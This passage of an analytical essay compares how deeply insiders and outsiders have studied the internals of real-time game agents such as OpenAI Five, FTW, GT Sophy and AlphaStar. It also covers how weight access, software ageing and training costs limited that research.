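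A causal test could take similar moments from two games, one shortly before the team attacks the top tower and one before it attacks the middle, and copy the LSTM states of all five heroes from the first game into the second. If the states contain a plan, the heroes should turn towards the top tower. If they contain only a summary of recent observations, new observations should soon correct them and the heroes should continue to the middle. Raiman and colleagues report no intervention on the LSTM state, so their study stays at depth 3. Other researchers have since intervened on recurrent networks that solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

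### FTW

Jaderberg and colleagues used a wider range of methods to study their Capture the Flag agent. They defined 200 yes-or-no features by asking 40 questions about the game at each of five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. For each feature, they trained a probe classifier on the agent's recurrent state, using 4.5 million game situations.

The FTW results are given as AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random moment when a statement about the game is true than to a random moment when it is false. Guessing gives 50%. For "both flags are stray", meaning both flags lie dropped away from their bases, the classifier scored 91% on FTW and 70% on a simpler agent trained only against itself. The comparison also included an untrained FTW network. These controls make it unlikely that the high scores came entirely from the classifiers,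 which remains possible for OpenAI Five's more powerful decoders.

FTW's state was especially informative about the past, as one would expect of an agent with good memory. But the game shows the flags' status on screen, so the agent doesn't have to remember everything the classifiers can read. During training, the classifiers could first read facts about the agent's own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about the teammate and tagging opponents.

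Single neurons came to represent some facts about the game. One neuron was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag and inactive otherwise. After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games one neuron carried it. To find such neurons, the researchers used 100 recorded games and looked for the single neuron and threshold that best separated cases where a fact was true from cases where it was false. They counted a neuron as selective if it was right at least 97% of the time. That standard is strict for common situations but lenient for rare ones, because if a teammate held the flag 3% of the time, always answering "no" would also be right 97% of the time. FTW had four highly selective neurons, and the simpler self-play agent had two.

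An investigator could test whether the teammate neuron affects behavior by holding the neuron at its active level while the teammate has no flag and seeing whether the agent starts to act like an escort. Jaderberg and colleagues describe reading the neuron's activity but not changing it.

The memory analysis examined a separate store where the network writes records of earlier moments and later reads them. On newly generated indoor maps, the agent at first read records of its own recent path. Once it had found the entrances to both bases, it mainly read records written there. The researchers compared these reads with random choices among places the agent had visited, so the preference for entrances doesn't just come from passing them often. They suggest that the records help the agent navigate. Erasing or exchanging the records would test this.

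In a related experiment, researchers trained FTW without the slower of its two recurrent layers. Pairs of complete agents captured 37 flags per match in a version of the game without opponents, while pairs without the slow layer captured 23. The layer therefore helps an agent learn good teamwork or navigation, but the comparison can't establish what it does in the finished agent, because the two kinds of agent learned separately.

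At depth 2, the researchers calculated saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affect an output. One neuron responds when an opponent holds the flag. Its map first highlighted the opponent carrying the flag, then highlighted the status display after the agent had tagged the carrier and the flag had been returned.

Their behavioural work belongs at depth 1. They sorted two-second pieces of play into 32 clusters, some of which matched tactics human players know, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to return. Agents began to follow a teammate often midway through training, then mostly stopped, and they defended their home base more near the end.

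As with KataGo, people also found a weakness by playing repeatedly that analysis of the network had not revealed. The two professional games testers who struggled on changing maps had previously practised on one fixed, complicated map, and after six hours they could consistently beat the agents there. They mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own captures to avoid them.

### GT Sophy and AlphaStar

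Sony's published analysis of GT Sophy's internals helped the developers decide which facts about a car to give the network. After the research agent's victory in 2021, the team prepared a version for the commercial game Gran Turismo 7, and by November 2023 that version had to drive more than 300 different cars. In Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024), an interview with the developers, research scientist Patrick MacAlpine explains how they chose. About 50 facts were available, including weight, horsepower and length, but only some were useful.

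The team used SHAP, a technique that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. It adapts the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a joint payoff among players according to what each contributes. For input i among n inputs, the value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where S runs through every set of the other inputs and f(S) is the network's output when it knows only the inputs in S. For the rest, it receives typical values. The fraction weights the sets so that the result is an average over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

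In a made-up example with two inputs, the network sets the throttle at 0.50 given neither input, 0.70 given only the car's drivetrain (which wheels the engine drives), 0.54 given only the car's weight, and 0.76 given both. Adding the drivetrain first raises the throttle by 0.20, and adding it second raises it by 0.22, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.21. Adding the weight raises the throttle by 0.04 or 0.06, so its value is 0.05. The two values sum to 0.26, the difference between 0.50 and 0.76. With 50 inputs there are far too many sets to try, so practical versions of SHAP use approximations.

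MacAlpine reports that the drivetrain was among the most important features, while a car's dry weight (its weight without fuel and other fluids) was a poor guide to its behaviour in a race. The interview gives no scores. This is a depth 2 result. A low score could mean either that the feature is irrelevant to driving or that the network did not learn to use it. The distinction mattered little to the developers, who could train a new version with different inputs and see whether it drove better.

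In testing, GT Sophy sometimes spun off the track when four or more cars were in view ahead, which had rarely happened in training. With a deadline approaching, its developers limited the number of cars the network had to take into account. For the final checks, they ran automated races on more than 1,000 PlayStation consoles. Such testing at depth 1 can make a product reliable without explaining the original fault.

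AlphaStar's two main publications contain less about its internals. DeepMind's 2019 account of the first matches includes an animation of a game with the network's inputs, activity, possible actions and predicted outcome side by side. The animation illustrates what the network computes but does not test any explanation of it. In the later paper on Grandmaster play, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions without human data or without certain parts of the network and compared their strength. Like the experiment with FTW's slow layer, these comparisons show what helps training but not how the finished AlphaStar decides which army to build.

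### Atari agents

Atari agents were the best ones for outsiders to study, because the games are simple and one researcher can train a competent network. In 2018, Sam Greydanus and colleagues published a method for making saliency maps of these agents. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's action preferences changed. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, strong players open a tunnel through the wall and let the ball bounce behind it. The maps of a trained agent highlighted the tunnel area, which suggested the agent had learned to aim for it.

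The same researchers also tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained an agent on screens with extra pixels that indicated the right move, and the saliency map showed that the agent depended on them. Such maps can therefore reveal a crude shortcut, but this is weaker evidence that they can identify a strategy.

Akanksha Atrey and colleagues tested that second use in 2020. They used reimplemented Atari games in which they could change the game itself and nothing else. If an agent looks for tunnels, a saliency map should highlight a tunnel wherever it appears. When they moved the pattern of bricks, the highlighting did not reliably follow the tunnel. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but do not confirm them. The same caution applies to the saliency maps of FTW, whose makers did not report tests of this kind.

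Researchers led by Felipe Petroski Such at Uber AI Labs released an Atari "model zoo", a collection of networks trained with several learning algorithms on dozens of games, together with tools for examining them. Other researchers could then attempt studies at depths 3 and 4 without training their own agents.

Some newer work still focuses on inputs. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) compresses the screen into 16 features and applies SHAP to data from 1,000 Atari episodes. It then builds a simpler policy from the results and tests how understandable and trustworthy people find it. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) modifies an agent's image-processing component so that people can see what the agent perceives. It evaluates this with a single data-efficient training method because reinforcement learning takes so long.

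Two studies from 2026 changed networks' internal activity. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Freeway. In the main condition, the image-processing layers kept their initial random weights and only the later layers learned. Of the 64 neurons in the first of these later layers, agents used only one to three in a fully predictable version of Pong, 17 to 26 in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders. Ordinary agents, whose image-processing layers also learn, nearly always used most or all of the 64.

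Norton then set the active neurons to zero, and every Pong agent's score fell to −21, the worst possible and the same as random play. This is a causal intervention, but it reveals little about what the neurons represent. Norton counts a neuron as active if its average output exceeds 0.01, so removing all the active ones leaves later layers with almost no signal. In the ordinary Pong agents it removes the entire layer, so the score would likely collapse whatever the neurons encoded.

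One Pong agent uses three neurons, and Norton separated those that distinguish between actions from those that track the expected score. In checkpoints from three other Pong agents, the set of active neurons stopped changing after 15 to 30 million steps, but the agents began to win only 35 to 105 million steps later. The score alone would not have revealed this early change. Three agents are too few to show how general the pattern is, and networks with untrained vision differ from those most researchers use.

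*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. A world model learns to simulate a game so that an agent can practise inside the simulation, but it does not choose the moves. Zhang trained linear probes to read facts such as the ball's position from each layer, and measured their accuracy by R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average. For the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, probes on the best layers scored 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, while a probe on the raw pixels scored −1.31. The paddle's position was almost perfectly readable from both models, but also from the pixels, so that result adds little.

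Zhang next shifted the activity h of a middle layer of IRIS along the direction ŵ that a probe had found:

h′ = h + α · ŵ.

Larger shifts (α) changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the information. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a larger disturbance in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. It also measures how much the predictions changed, not whether the simulated ball moved to the position corresponding to the shift. The causal studies of Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero compared important components with unimportant ones, which makes their results easier to interpret.

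### StarCraft II without a champion agent

Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, studied how people make sense of StarCraft agents. They could not find a real agent that played well enough, so they showed 20 students who knew StarCraft a recorded 16-minute game between two human professionals and told them that one player was an AI. Most of the students believed this, and one remarked that the player "must have been programmed" to repeat an action.

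The students worked in pairs and tried to understand the supposed agent's decisions. Of the roughly 200 questions they asked aloud, more than 70% were about what was happening, for example whether a player had just killed a scout. Only 10% were about why the player had or had not done something. Earlier research on explanations had found "why" questions much more common. With so many events happening at once, observers may first need help noticing the decisions they might want explained. The study involved no network, so it provides no evidence about what happens inside one.

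Later studies used trained agents on small parts of StarCraft II. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022), Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues at the research institute SRI International set up battles in which the main goal was to capture an enemy command centre. They recorded the play of a trained agent and of a hand-written program as sequences of yes-or-no facts, grouped similar recordings, and searched for logical formulas that described each group. The formulas can express order in time, such as "the units avoid the enemy until they reach the target". This method can reveal that an agent uses different strategies under different conditions, but it is at depth 1 because it works equally well on the hand-written program, which has no neural network.

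*BET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains agents in a cooperative StarCraft II task by building a transparent imitation of them. The method collects game states and the agent's actions, finds groups of similar states in which the agent always does the same thing, and represents each group by a typical example. It predicts the agent's action in a new state by comparing that state with the examples, and it treats states far from all of them as more prone to error. It is designed for investigators who cannot see the network, so it can explain a closed agent if someone supplies enough recorded play. Even a perfect imitation would not show that the agent reaches its decisions by the same comparisons, so this too is depth 1.

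Neither study examined an agent that plays the full game at a high level, such as AlphaStar or the open-weight DI-star.

### The gap between the two literatures

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call interpretability "anecdotal" in their field and describe the work on chess engines such as AlphaZero as more extensive. Their field includes AlphaStar but not single-player Atari games, so it only partly overlaps with real-time agents. Poupart and colleagues also want to persuade other researchers to do more of this work, which gives them a reason to stress how little exists.

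Poupart and colleagues cite six works on interpretability in multi-agent learning and six on AlphaZero, so the number of papers may be a poor measure of the gap. They base their judgement on reading the literature rather than on a systematic count of studies. The difference in depth is clearer. Outsiders intervened causally on strong chess and Go networks and traced parts of their calculations, while the studies of OpenAI Five, FTW, GT Sophy and AlphaStar in the table all came from insiders and went no deeper than depth 3. The two studies that reached depth 4 examined small Atari agents and simulations of Atari games.

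| Agent or system | Study | Insiders or outsiders | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Raiman and colleagues | Mostly insiders | 3 |
| FTW | Jaderberg and colleagues | Insiders | 1, 2 and 3 |
| GT Sophy (commercial version) | Sony AI | Insiders | 1 and 2 |
| AlphaStar | Vinyals and colleagues | Insiders | 1 |
| Atari agents | Greydanus and colleagues | Outsiders | 2 |
| Atari agents | Atrey and colleagues | Outsiders | 2, with tests of the maps |
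| Small Atari agents | Norton | Outsider | 4 |
| Atari world models | Zhang | Outsider | 3 and 4 |
| StarCraft II battles | Sequeira and colleagues | Outsiders | 1 |
| StarCraft II cooperative task | Liu and colleagues | Outsiders | 1 |
| Human professional presented as an AI | Penney and colleagues | Outsiders | None |

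## Did closed weights and retirement prevent deeper study?

Lack of access to weights is the simplest explanation for the gap. Researchers need a network's weights to apply activation patching, and AlphaStar, OpenAI Five, FTW and GT Sophy have no known public weights. Outsiders carried out all the causal interventions on chess and Go networks described above, and they had the weights in every case.

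Recorded games are a poor substitute for access to the network. Suppose a replay shows AlphaStar's scout finding a building that produces aircraft, and AlphaStar building anti-aircraft units two minutes later. The sighting may have prompted this, but AlphaStar might build those units at that stage of every game. Researchers with the network could test this by running the agent again from the same point with the building hidden. For a deeper test, they could leave the game unchanged and replace the agent's recurrent state with the state from a game in which the scout found nothing.

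Hardware would not have been much of an obstacle. Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar has 139 million weights, needs only 55 million of them to play, and ran each agent on a single high-end consumer graphics card. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is of similar size, and OpenAI Five's is only slightly larger. Training these agents took far more computing power, but an outsider with the finished weights would not have had to repeat it.

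### What the makers released

With its 2019 paper on AlphaStar, DeepMind released replays of the online games, the raw results, pseudocode for the learning algorithms and details of the network's architecture, but not the agent itself. The paper's *Reporting Summary* (Vinyals, 2019) gives the number of online games as 360. Only a quarter of them, 30 for each of the three races, show the final version of the agent, and the rest show versions from earlier in training. By comparison, DeepMind's analysis of the training league used about 130 million games between agents.

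In August 2022 DeepMind opened a public code repository with network architectures, tools for reading replays, and scripts for training and evaluating an agent that learns from recorded human games. DeepMind left out the code for online reinforcement learning, the stage in which AlphaStar improved by playing. Imitating people placed AlphaStar above 84% of rated players, and reinforcement learning in league training raised this to 99.8%.

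It is less clear whether DeepMind released any trained weights with this code. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) lists a "supervised learning agent" among the open-sourced items, which could mean a trained network or only the program for training one. The repository is too small to hold the weights. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, gives the repository's size as 281 kilobytes, while 55 million weights at four bytes each would take 220 megabytes. DeepMind could have stored them elsewhere, but the repository has no published releases and its main page doesn't link to any weights.

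If such weights exist, they belong to a much weaker agent. Mathieu and colleagues rate their imitation agent at 1,380 and the final AlphaStar at 2,968. On their scale, the probability of beating an opponent rated d points higher is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

The gap of 1,588 points corresponds to roughly one win in 9,000 games, but the estimate is imprecise because AlphaStar won virtually all its test games. The imitation agent also has no recurrent state. In early experiments, a version with an LSTM won 70% of its games against the built-in opponent and a version without memory won 84%, so the researchers left memory out of their main agents. An outsider therefore could not use this agent to study how AlphaStar keeps track of enemies it can no longer see.

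OpenAI released replays of OpenAI Five's games. Berner and colleagues used OpenAI Five Arena, four days of public play in April 2019, to test whether unusual play could beat the agent consistently. The agent played 3,193 teams and lost 42 games. It won 99.4% of its games, or 99.0% excluding those that people abandoned. Public access ended with the Arena, and OpenAI ended the training run the next day.

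FTW has been the least accessible of the four. People played it in matches that DeepMind arranged, and it has no known public version.

GT Sophy is the only one of these agents the public can still play. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) traces the agent's releases in the commercial game Gran Turismo 7, from a limited event on four circuits in February 2023 to a permanent feature that November. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on. Buyers can race against the agent, but Sony gives them no way to run the network on their own inputs or read its internal activity.

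The agent they race is also different from the one that beat the champions. In GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next*, Sony AI researcher Kaushik Subramanian says that version 2.0 is "not superhuman, and that was the intention". Sony AI wanted an opponent that many more players could enjoy. This version sometimes mistimes a corner and leaves the track, which is meant to make it feel more like a human driver. A player who finds a weakness in it therefore learns little about the 2021 agent.

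Some outside researchers have worked with GT Sophy's trained network. Sony AI describes a project, led by researchers at Berkeley with one co-author from Sony, that placed a planning program on top of the network. The planner could adjust the driving style, for example to make it more conservative, using as few as 100 laps of data, while a comparison method needed 80,000. The project changed how the agent drives but did not investigate how the network works. Still, it shows that a company can give selected researchers access to an agent without publishing the weights.

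| Agent | Public material besides papers | Who could play against it | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Replays, pseudocode, architecture, code for learning from human games | Ladder players who opted in, without knowing when they faced it | None known for the final agent |
| OpenAI Five | Replays | Anyone, for four days in April 2019 | None known |
| FTW | None known | People in matches arranged by DeepMind | None known |
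| GT Sophy | None known | Owners of Gran Turismo 7, against later versions | None known |

### What replays, play, code and weights permit

Replays allow study at depth 1, the description of behaviour. Researchers can count which units AlphaStar builds, measure how fast it acts and compare its openings with human ones. But they cannot choose the situations it faces, and they have only 30 games per race of the final AlphaStar playing against people.

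Players who face an agent are also limited to depth 1, but they can set up situations, repeat them and learn which ones the agent handles badly. DeepMind designed its test of AlphaStar to prevent such learning. Opponents had agreed to take part but did not know which of their games were against AlphaStar. When the agent lost its anonymity during the middle round of testing, DeepMind stopped the round and later spread the final games over several accounts. These precautions made the rating more reliable but also made repeated probing nearly impossible.

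The Arena allowed repeated play, but teams averaged just over two games each, so few can have played many. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. The win count alone is not enough to tell whether a repeat winner had found a dependable method or was just a strong team that played well several times.

GT Sophy's players have more control. Since March 2025 they have been able to choose its car and track, tune the car, and set the rates of tyre and fuel consumption. A patient player could get close to depth 2, the study of which inputs matter, by changing one of these settings at a time. But the method is crude, because changing the car soon changes many of the network's other inputs. For example, a heavier car has to brake earlier and reaches the next corner at a different speed.

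Matches alone revealed some of AlphaStar's strengths and weaknesses. DeepMind published comments by three StarCraft professionals. Dario Wünsch thought AlphaStar was very good at judging when to fight and when to withdraw. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer found its play so unusual that he wondered how much of the game professionals had explored. Grzegorz Komincz could still spot some of its weaknesses. In a separate statement in the AlphaStar paper, Wünsch added that the agent sometimes missed things when he did several at once.

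These expert observations are useful but general, and DeepMind chose which ones to publish. All three players had advised the project, and Wünsch was a co-author of the paper. Nobody measured whether they played better afterwards, although Schut and colleagues did measure this for the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts.

Watching an agent can also be enough to find a serious fault. A week before GT Sophy's first event in July 2021, internal tests showed that it was crashing into opponents and blocking them aggressively. Testers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo, warned that such driving would get it disqualified. Sony AI changed the rewards and trained new agents within the week. The developers could see the fault and check that the new agents drove better without identifying what in the old network had caused the fault.

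Researchers who have an agent's code but not its weights can study the original agent only through its recorded games. The code shows what the network receives and how its parts connect, and researchers can use it to train a new agent of the same design if they can afford to. But findings about the new agent may not apply to the original. For example, AlphaZero training runs that used the same method settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez.

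With the weights, outsiders can work at depths 2, 3 and 4 and attempt depth 5. They can also learn far more from the replays. A replay does not contain AlphaStar's recurrent state, but someone with the network could recover that state throughout the game by feeding it the recorded observations and actions. They could then train probe classifiers on the state or copy it into another game.

The weights alone would not be enough to run OpenAI Five. At each step, its network receives about 16,000 values that OpenAI's software extracts from the game, and the agent also depends on OpenAI's hand-written scripts. An outsider would need that software, or a description good enough to rebuild it, and a compatible version of Dota 2.

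### How agents go out of use

An agent can go out of use because its maker stops running it, because its developers turn to other work and the software it relies on changes, or because the game changes. Each of these causes different problems for later study.

When the maker stops running an agent, outsiders can no longer play against it and have to rely on recordings. This happened to OpenAI Five in April 2019. The maker can still run the agent if it keeps the weights, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. Mathieu and colleagues played the original AlphaStar agents against their new ones for a paper published in 2023. An earlier version of the work, *StarCraft II Unplugged*, appeared in 2021, so the test games may be that old. DeepMind could therefore still run AlphaStar about two years after its ladder games, and perhaps for much longer.

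Ageing software makes surviving weights harder to use. AlphaStar's networks ran on TensorFlow 1.0, a library for neural networks, with custom extensions. DeepMind wrote the analysis code in Python 2.7, a version of the programming language that lost official support two months after the paper appeared. The 2022 repository uses Python 3.9. Anyone studying an old agent has to either preserve the old software or rewrite it and check that the network still behaves the same way.

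Unwritten knowledge can also be lost. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they settled many details of OpenAI Five, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests. Once the team has moved to other projects, an investigator who finds an odd component may have nobody to ask why it is there.

Publishers of commercial games keep patching the rules, units and maps, a problem that chess and Go researchers don't have. A chess engine from 2017 still plays the current game. Blizzard, which publishes StarCraft II, changed the selection of ladder maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's online games. DeepMind did not retrain the agent and used only the four maps that remained from the earlier set.

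OpenAI had to deal with larger changes. During ten months of training it modified OpenAI Five's network more than twenty times, partly to keep up with new versions of Dota 2 and partly because its own code and training methods had changed. It calls these modifications surgery. In the simplest case, the new network π̂ has to assign the same action probabilities as the old network π for every observation o:

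π̂(o) = π(o) for all o.

Training then continues from the new network, which may have extra inputs or larger layers. OpenAI switched to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the match against OG, which it could not have done if it had needed to train from scratch. Surgery can keep an agent current, but only while its maker still has the weights and is willing to pay for more training.

DI-star is an openly released StarCraft II agent whose developers stopped following the game's patches. They trained it on versions 4.8.2 to 4.9.3. In March 2022 Blizzard released patch 5.0.9, and the developers reported that some of its changes had a "huge impact on performance", so they decided to keep using version 4.10.0 for evaluation. According to their instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *DI-star* page reproduces, opening a supplied replay file makes StarCraft II download the old version automatically.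 Anyone can then run the agent in a game close to the one it learned.

Game patches do more harm to comparisons with human players than to research on a network's internals. Developers need the current version of the game to test an agent against today's professionals, but researchers can do activation patching with an old version as long as it still runs. Access to old versions depends on the publisher, though. If Blizzard stopped supplying version 4.10.0, outsiders who had not kept a copy could no longer run DI-star under the conditions its developers chose. Old replays are also at risk because patches may change the replay format, as Blizzard warned in *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived*, its announcement of tools for AI researchers.

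### Why insiders did not go further

AlphaZero is the main problem for the idea that lack of access prevented deeper study. DeepMind kept its weights closed too, yet McGrath and colleagues examined the network in detail five years after it appeared, and Schut and colleagues later used it to teach grandmasters. Neither closed weights nor a system's age prevents research by people inside the company that holds the weights.

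DeepMind had a similar opportunity with AlphaStar. When Mathieu and colleagues returned to it, they used it as a benchmark opponent and measured how often it won. They did not report reading facts from its recurrent state, the natural counterpart to the work on AlphaZero.

Raiman and colleagues at OpenAI had nearly everything a causal test requires. They could run the agent, record its LSTM states and replay important moments from its matches. Someone with that access can normally change a network's internal activity as well as read it, so closed weights cannot explain why they recorded the agent's activity without changing it.

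Insiders studied AlphaZero and the real-time agents to more similar depths than researchers as a whole did. McGrath and colleagues also stopped at depth 3 in their study of AlphaZero. The studies of FTW and OpenAI Five date from 2018 and 2019, before activation patching became common, so it would be unfair to expect them to use it. But DeepMind later studied AlphaZero again, using newer methods and working with a chess champion, and no comparable study of AlphaStar, FTW or OpenAI Five followed.

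Lack of access therefore explains the shortage of causal interventions better than the shortage of insider research. Outsiders did the causal work on chess and Go networks, but they had no comparably strong StarCraft or Dota agent to work on. Publishing AlphaStar's weights would have made such studies possible, though researchers might still not have done them.

Cost may have influenced the insiders' choices. Berner and colleagues write that it was "not practical to investigate all the details" of OpenAI Five because each experiment was so large and expensive. Their remark mainly concerns experiments that require new training, such as removing part of the network and retraining to see whether that part mattered. The work that remained to be done, recording and altering a finished network's activity, costs far less.

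## Did training cost prevent open reproductions?

Outsiders who cannot get a network's weights can try to train a copy, as volunteers did for DeepMind's chess and Go networks. The training-cost explanation is that nobody did the same for the real-time agents because only large companies could afford to.

### How volunteers rebuilt the Go and chess engines

AlphaZero's training method consists of playing and learning. The current network plays games against itself with the help of search, and the program records each position, the moves the search rated highest and the game's result. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network predicts those moves and results more accurately. Playing takes far more computation than learning because the search evaluates hundreds of positions for each move.

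Volunteers can easily share the work of playing training games. Each computer downloads the latest network, plays whole games and uploads the records to a central server, which does the learning. The computers don't need to communicate during a game, so one that is slow or switched off doesn't hold up the others. The games also stay useful for a while after the network has improved. KataGo learned from a moving window of recent games that eventually held about 22 million positions.

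Volunteers began generating training games for Leela Zero in 2017. It took more than a year to reach the top level, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog by KataGo's creator, David Wu. Wu (2019), a paper with the same title, notes that Leela Zero also learned partly from games generated by the stronger networks of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open reproduction of AlphaZero. Leela Zero's largest network has 47 million weights, about a third as many as AlphaStar, so an ordinary graphics card can run it. Leela Chess Zero, which Gary Linscott and others adapted from Leela Zero, also gets its training games from volunteers.

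KataGo started with one programmer and a sponsor. Its KataGo code page lists three major training runs on private or sponsored machines before volunteers joined. In the 2019 run, an average of about 27 V100s (a type of data-centre GPU) trained for 19 days:

27 × 19 = 513 V100-days, or about 1.4 V100-years.

ELF OpenGo had needed about 74 V100-years to reach a slightly lower strength than KataGo. Wu saved most of this compute by changing the training method. KataGo searches a quarter of its moves deeply and plays the rest quickly, so it finishes more games in the same time and gets more evidence about which positions win. Without this change, training would have taken about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength. KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, which helps the learning algorithm locate the source of a wrong evaluation. Without that prediction,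 training would have taken about 1.65 times as long. Wu could measure such effects because a test run lasted only about two days.

KataGo's public training began in November 2020 from the last sponsored network. By autumn 2026, its training site had recorded 106 million games from 1,520 users. The five largest contributors supplied about a third of these games, so the project depends heavily on a few people with a lot of hardware. The project has uploaded 958 networks from successive stages of this run. Outsiders can use them to study how KataGo's knowledge developed, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero with weights that only insiders had.

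### What the real-time agents cost

AlphaStar's final training run lasted 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents at once, each on 32 third-generation TPUs, Google's own processors for neural networks. Each of these TPU devices has eight cores, so the total is

12 × 32 × 8 × 44 = 135,168 core-days.

There is no exact conversion between TPU cores and GPUs. By rated peak speed, one core is about half as fast as a V100, which would make AlphaStar's total about 68,000 V100-days. The cores may have done better in practice. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong et al., 2020) reports that each of AlphaStar's learning cores processed 390 game steps a second, while each V100 training the paper's own StarCraft II agent processed 210 with a much smaller network. Counting each core as a full V100 gives 135,000 V100-days.

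Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation by the time of its match against OG. One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The figure covers only the learning, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Another 30% went to a similar number of GPUs that computed the agents' actions, 30% to CPUs running Dota 2, and the rest to other machines.

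A second training run makes a conversion to GPU-days possible. After beating OG, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the finished code and settings. Each learning GPU processed 120 samples of 16 steps at a time, and all of them together processed about 983,000 steps, so there were about 983,000 / (120 × 16) = 512 GPUs. They ran from 18 May to 12 July 2019:

512 × 55 = 28,160 GPU-days for learning.

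Adding the GPUs that chose actions doubles this to about 56,000 GPU-days. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days for learning, and OpenAI Five used 770. If OpenAI Five's GPUs worked at the same rate as Rerun's, its total was about 56,000 × 770 / 150, or 290,000 GPU-days. This is a rough estimate, since the number of machines changed during OpenAI Five's 180 days of training and the GPUs were not necessarily V100s.

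GT Sophy's hardware is harder to compare. Sony AI had more than 1,000 PlayStation consoles available, but they ran the game while separate processors trained the network, so the number of consoles is a poor measure of training cost.

| System | Hardware and time | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2019 run | 27 V100s for 19 days | 513 V100-days |
| KataGo, all training up to 2022 | Sponsored machines, then volunteers | Over 15,000 V100-days |
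| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100s for 13 to 14 days | 27,000 V100-days |
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs for several days | 15,000 TPU-days, on older TPUs than AlphaStar's |
| TStarBot-X | 144 V100s for 57 days | 8,208 V100-days |
| AlphaStar | 384 eight-core TPUs for 44 days | 68,000 to 135,000 V100-days |
| OpenAI Rerun | About 1,000 GPUs for 55 days | 56,000 GPU-days |
| OpenAI Five | Up to about 3,000 GPUs for 180 days | 290,000 GPU-days |

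*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the study of the attack on KataGo, gives the figure for KataGo up to 2022, which is nearly twice TStarBot-X's total. Supporters of a Go engine therefore provided more GPU time than the technology company Tencent used for the main run of a strong StarCraft II agent. A copy of AlphaStar would have needed at least four times as much as KataGo had used by then, and a copy of OpenAI Five nearly 20 times as much. These totals make it implausible that volunteers could have trained full copies, but they don't rule out smaller agents.

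### Why volunteers could not easily share the work

OpenAI Five's training would have been difficult to spread over home computers, even with enough of them, because its learning algorithm works best on games the current version of the network has just played. Early in the project, OpenAI's machines finished a whole game, which could take two hours, before sending it off for training. By then the network had changed thousands of times, and the game was often useless or even harmful to learn from.

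In the final system, the machines sent data about once a minute. When Berner and colleagues deliberately fed the learning algorithm older data, a lag of about eight network versions, or a few minutes, slowed training significantly. Using each piece of data two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all. These tests covered only about the first week of training, at an eighth of Rerun's scale, so the effects might differ later in training. But they suggest that an overnight upload from a volunteer's computer would have been much less useful to OpenAI Five than to Leela Zero.

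StarCraft II training tolerated older data somewhat better. AlphaStar's algorithm corrected for differences between the network that played a game and the one learning from it, and it used each piece of data twice. TStarBot-X used each piece about five times. Still, the machines playing AlphaStar's games fetched new weights every ten seconds. Researchers have since trained language and image networks on volunteers' computers, with those computers sharing the learning as well as the production of data, so a different algorithm might make volunteer training of a real-time agent feasible.

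Running the games also takes a lot of computation. The rules of Go take almost no time to compute compared with the network's evaluations. Training AlphaStar's 12 agents involved running 192,000 StarCraft II matches at once, 16,000 per agent, on about 50,000 processor cores. Volunteers would have had to install and run a compatible copy of the game as well as the network.

### TStarBot-X and mini-AlphaStar

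Han and colleagues at Tencent first tried to follow AlphaStar's method on a much smaller budget, but the cost was hard to reduce. StarCraft II strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so an agent that trains only against itself may keep changing strategy without getting better overall. DeepMind dealt with this by training a league of three main agents, one for each race, and nine "exploiters", which looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. Only the main agents went on to play people, so three-quarters of the TPUs were used to train opponents for them to train against. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the extra agents greatly increased the computation.

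Tencent's version had one main agent and four exploiters. DeepMind's learning machines processed game steps about 30 times as fast:

(1,536 cores × 390) / (96 GPUs × 210) ≈ 30.

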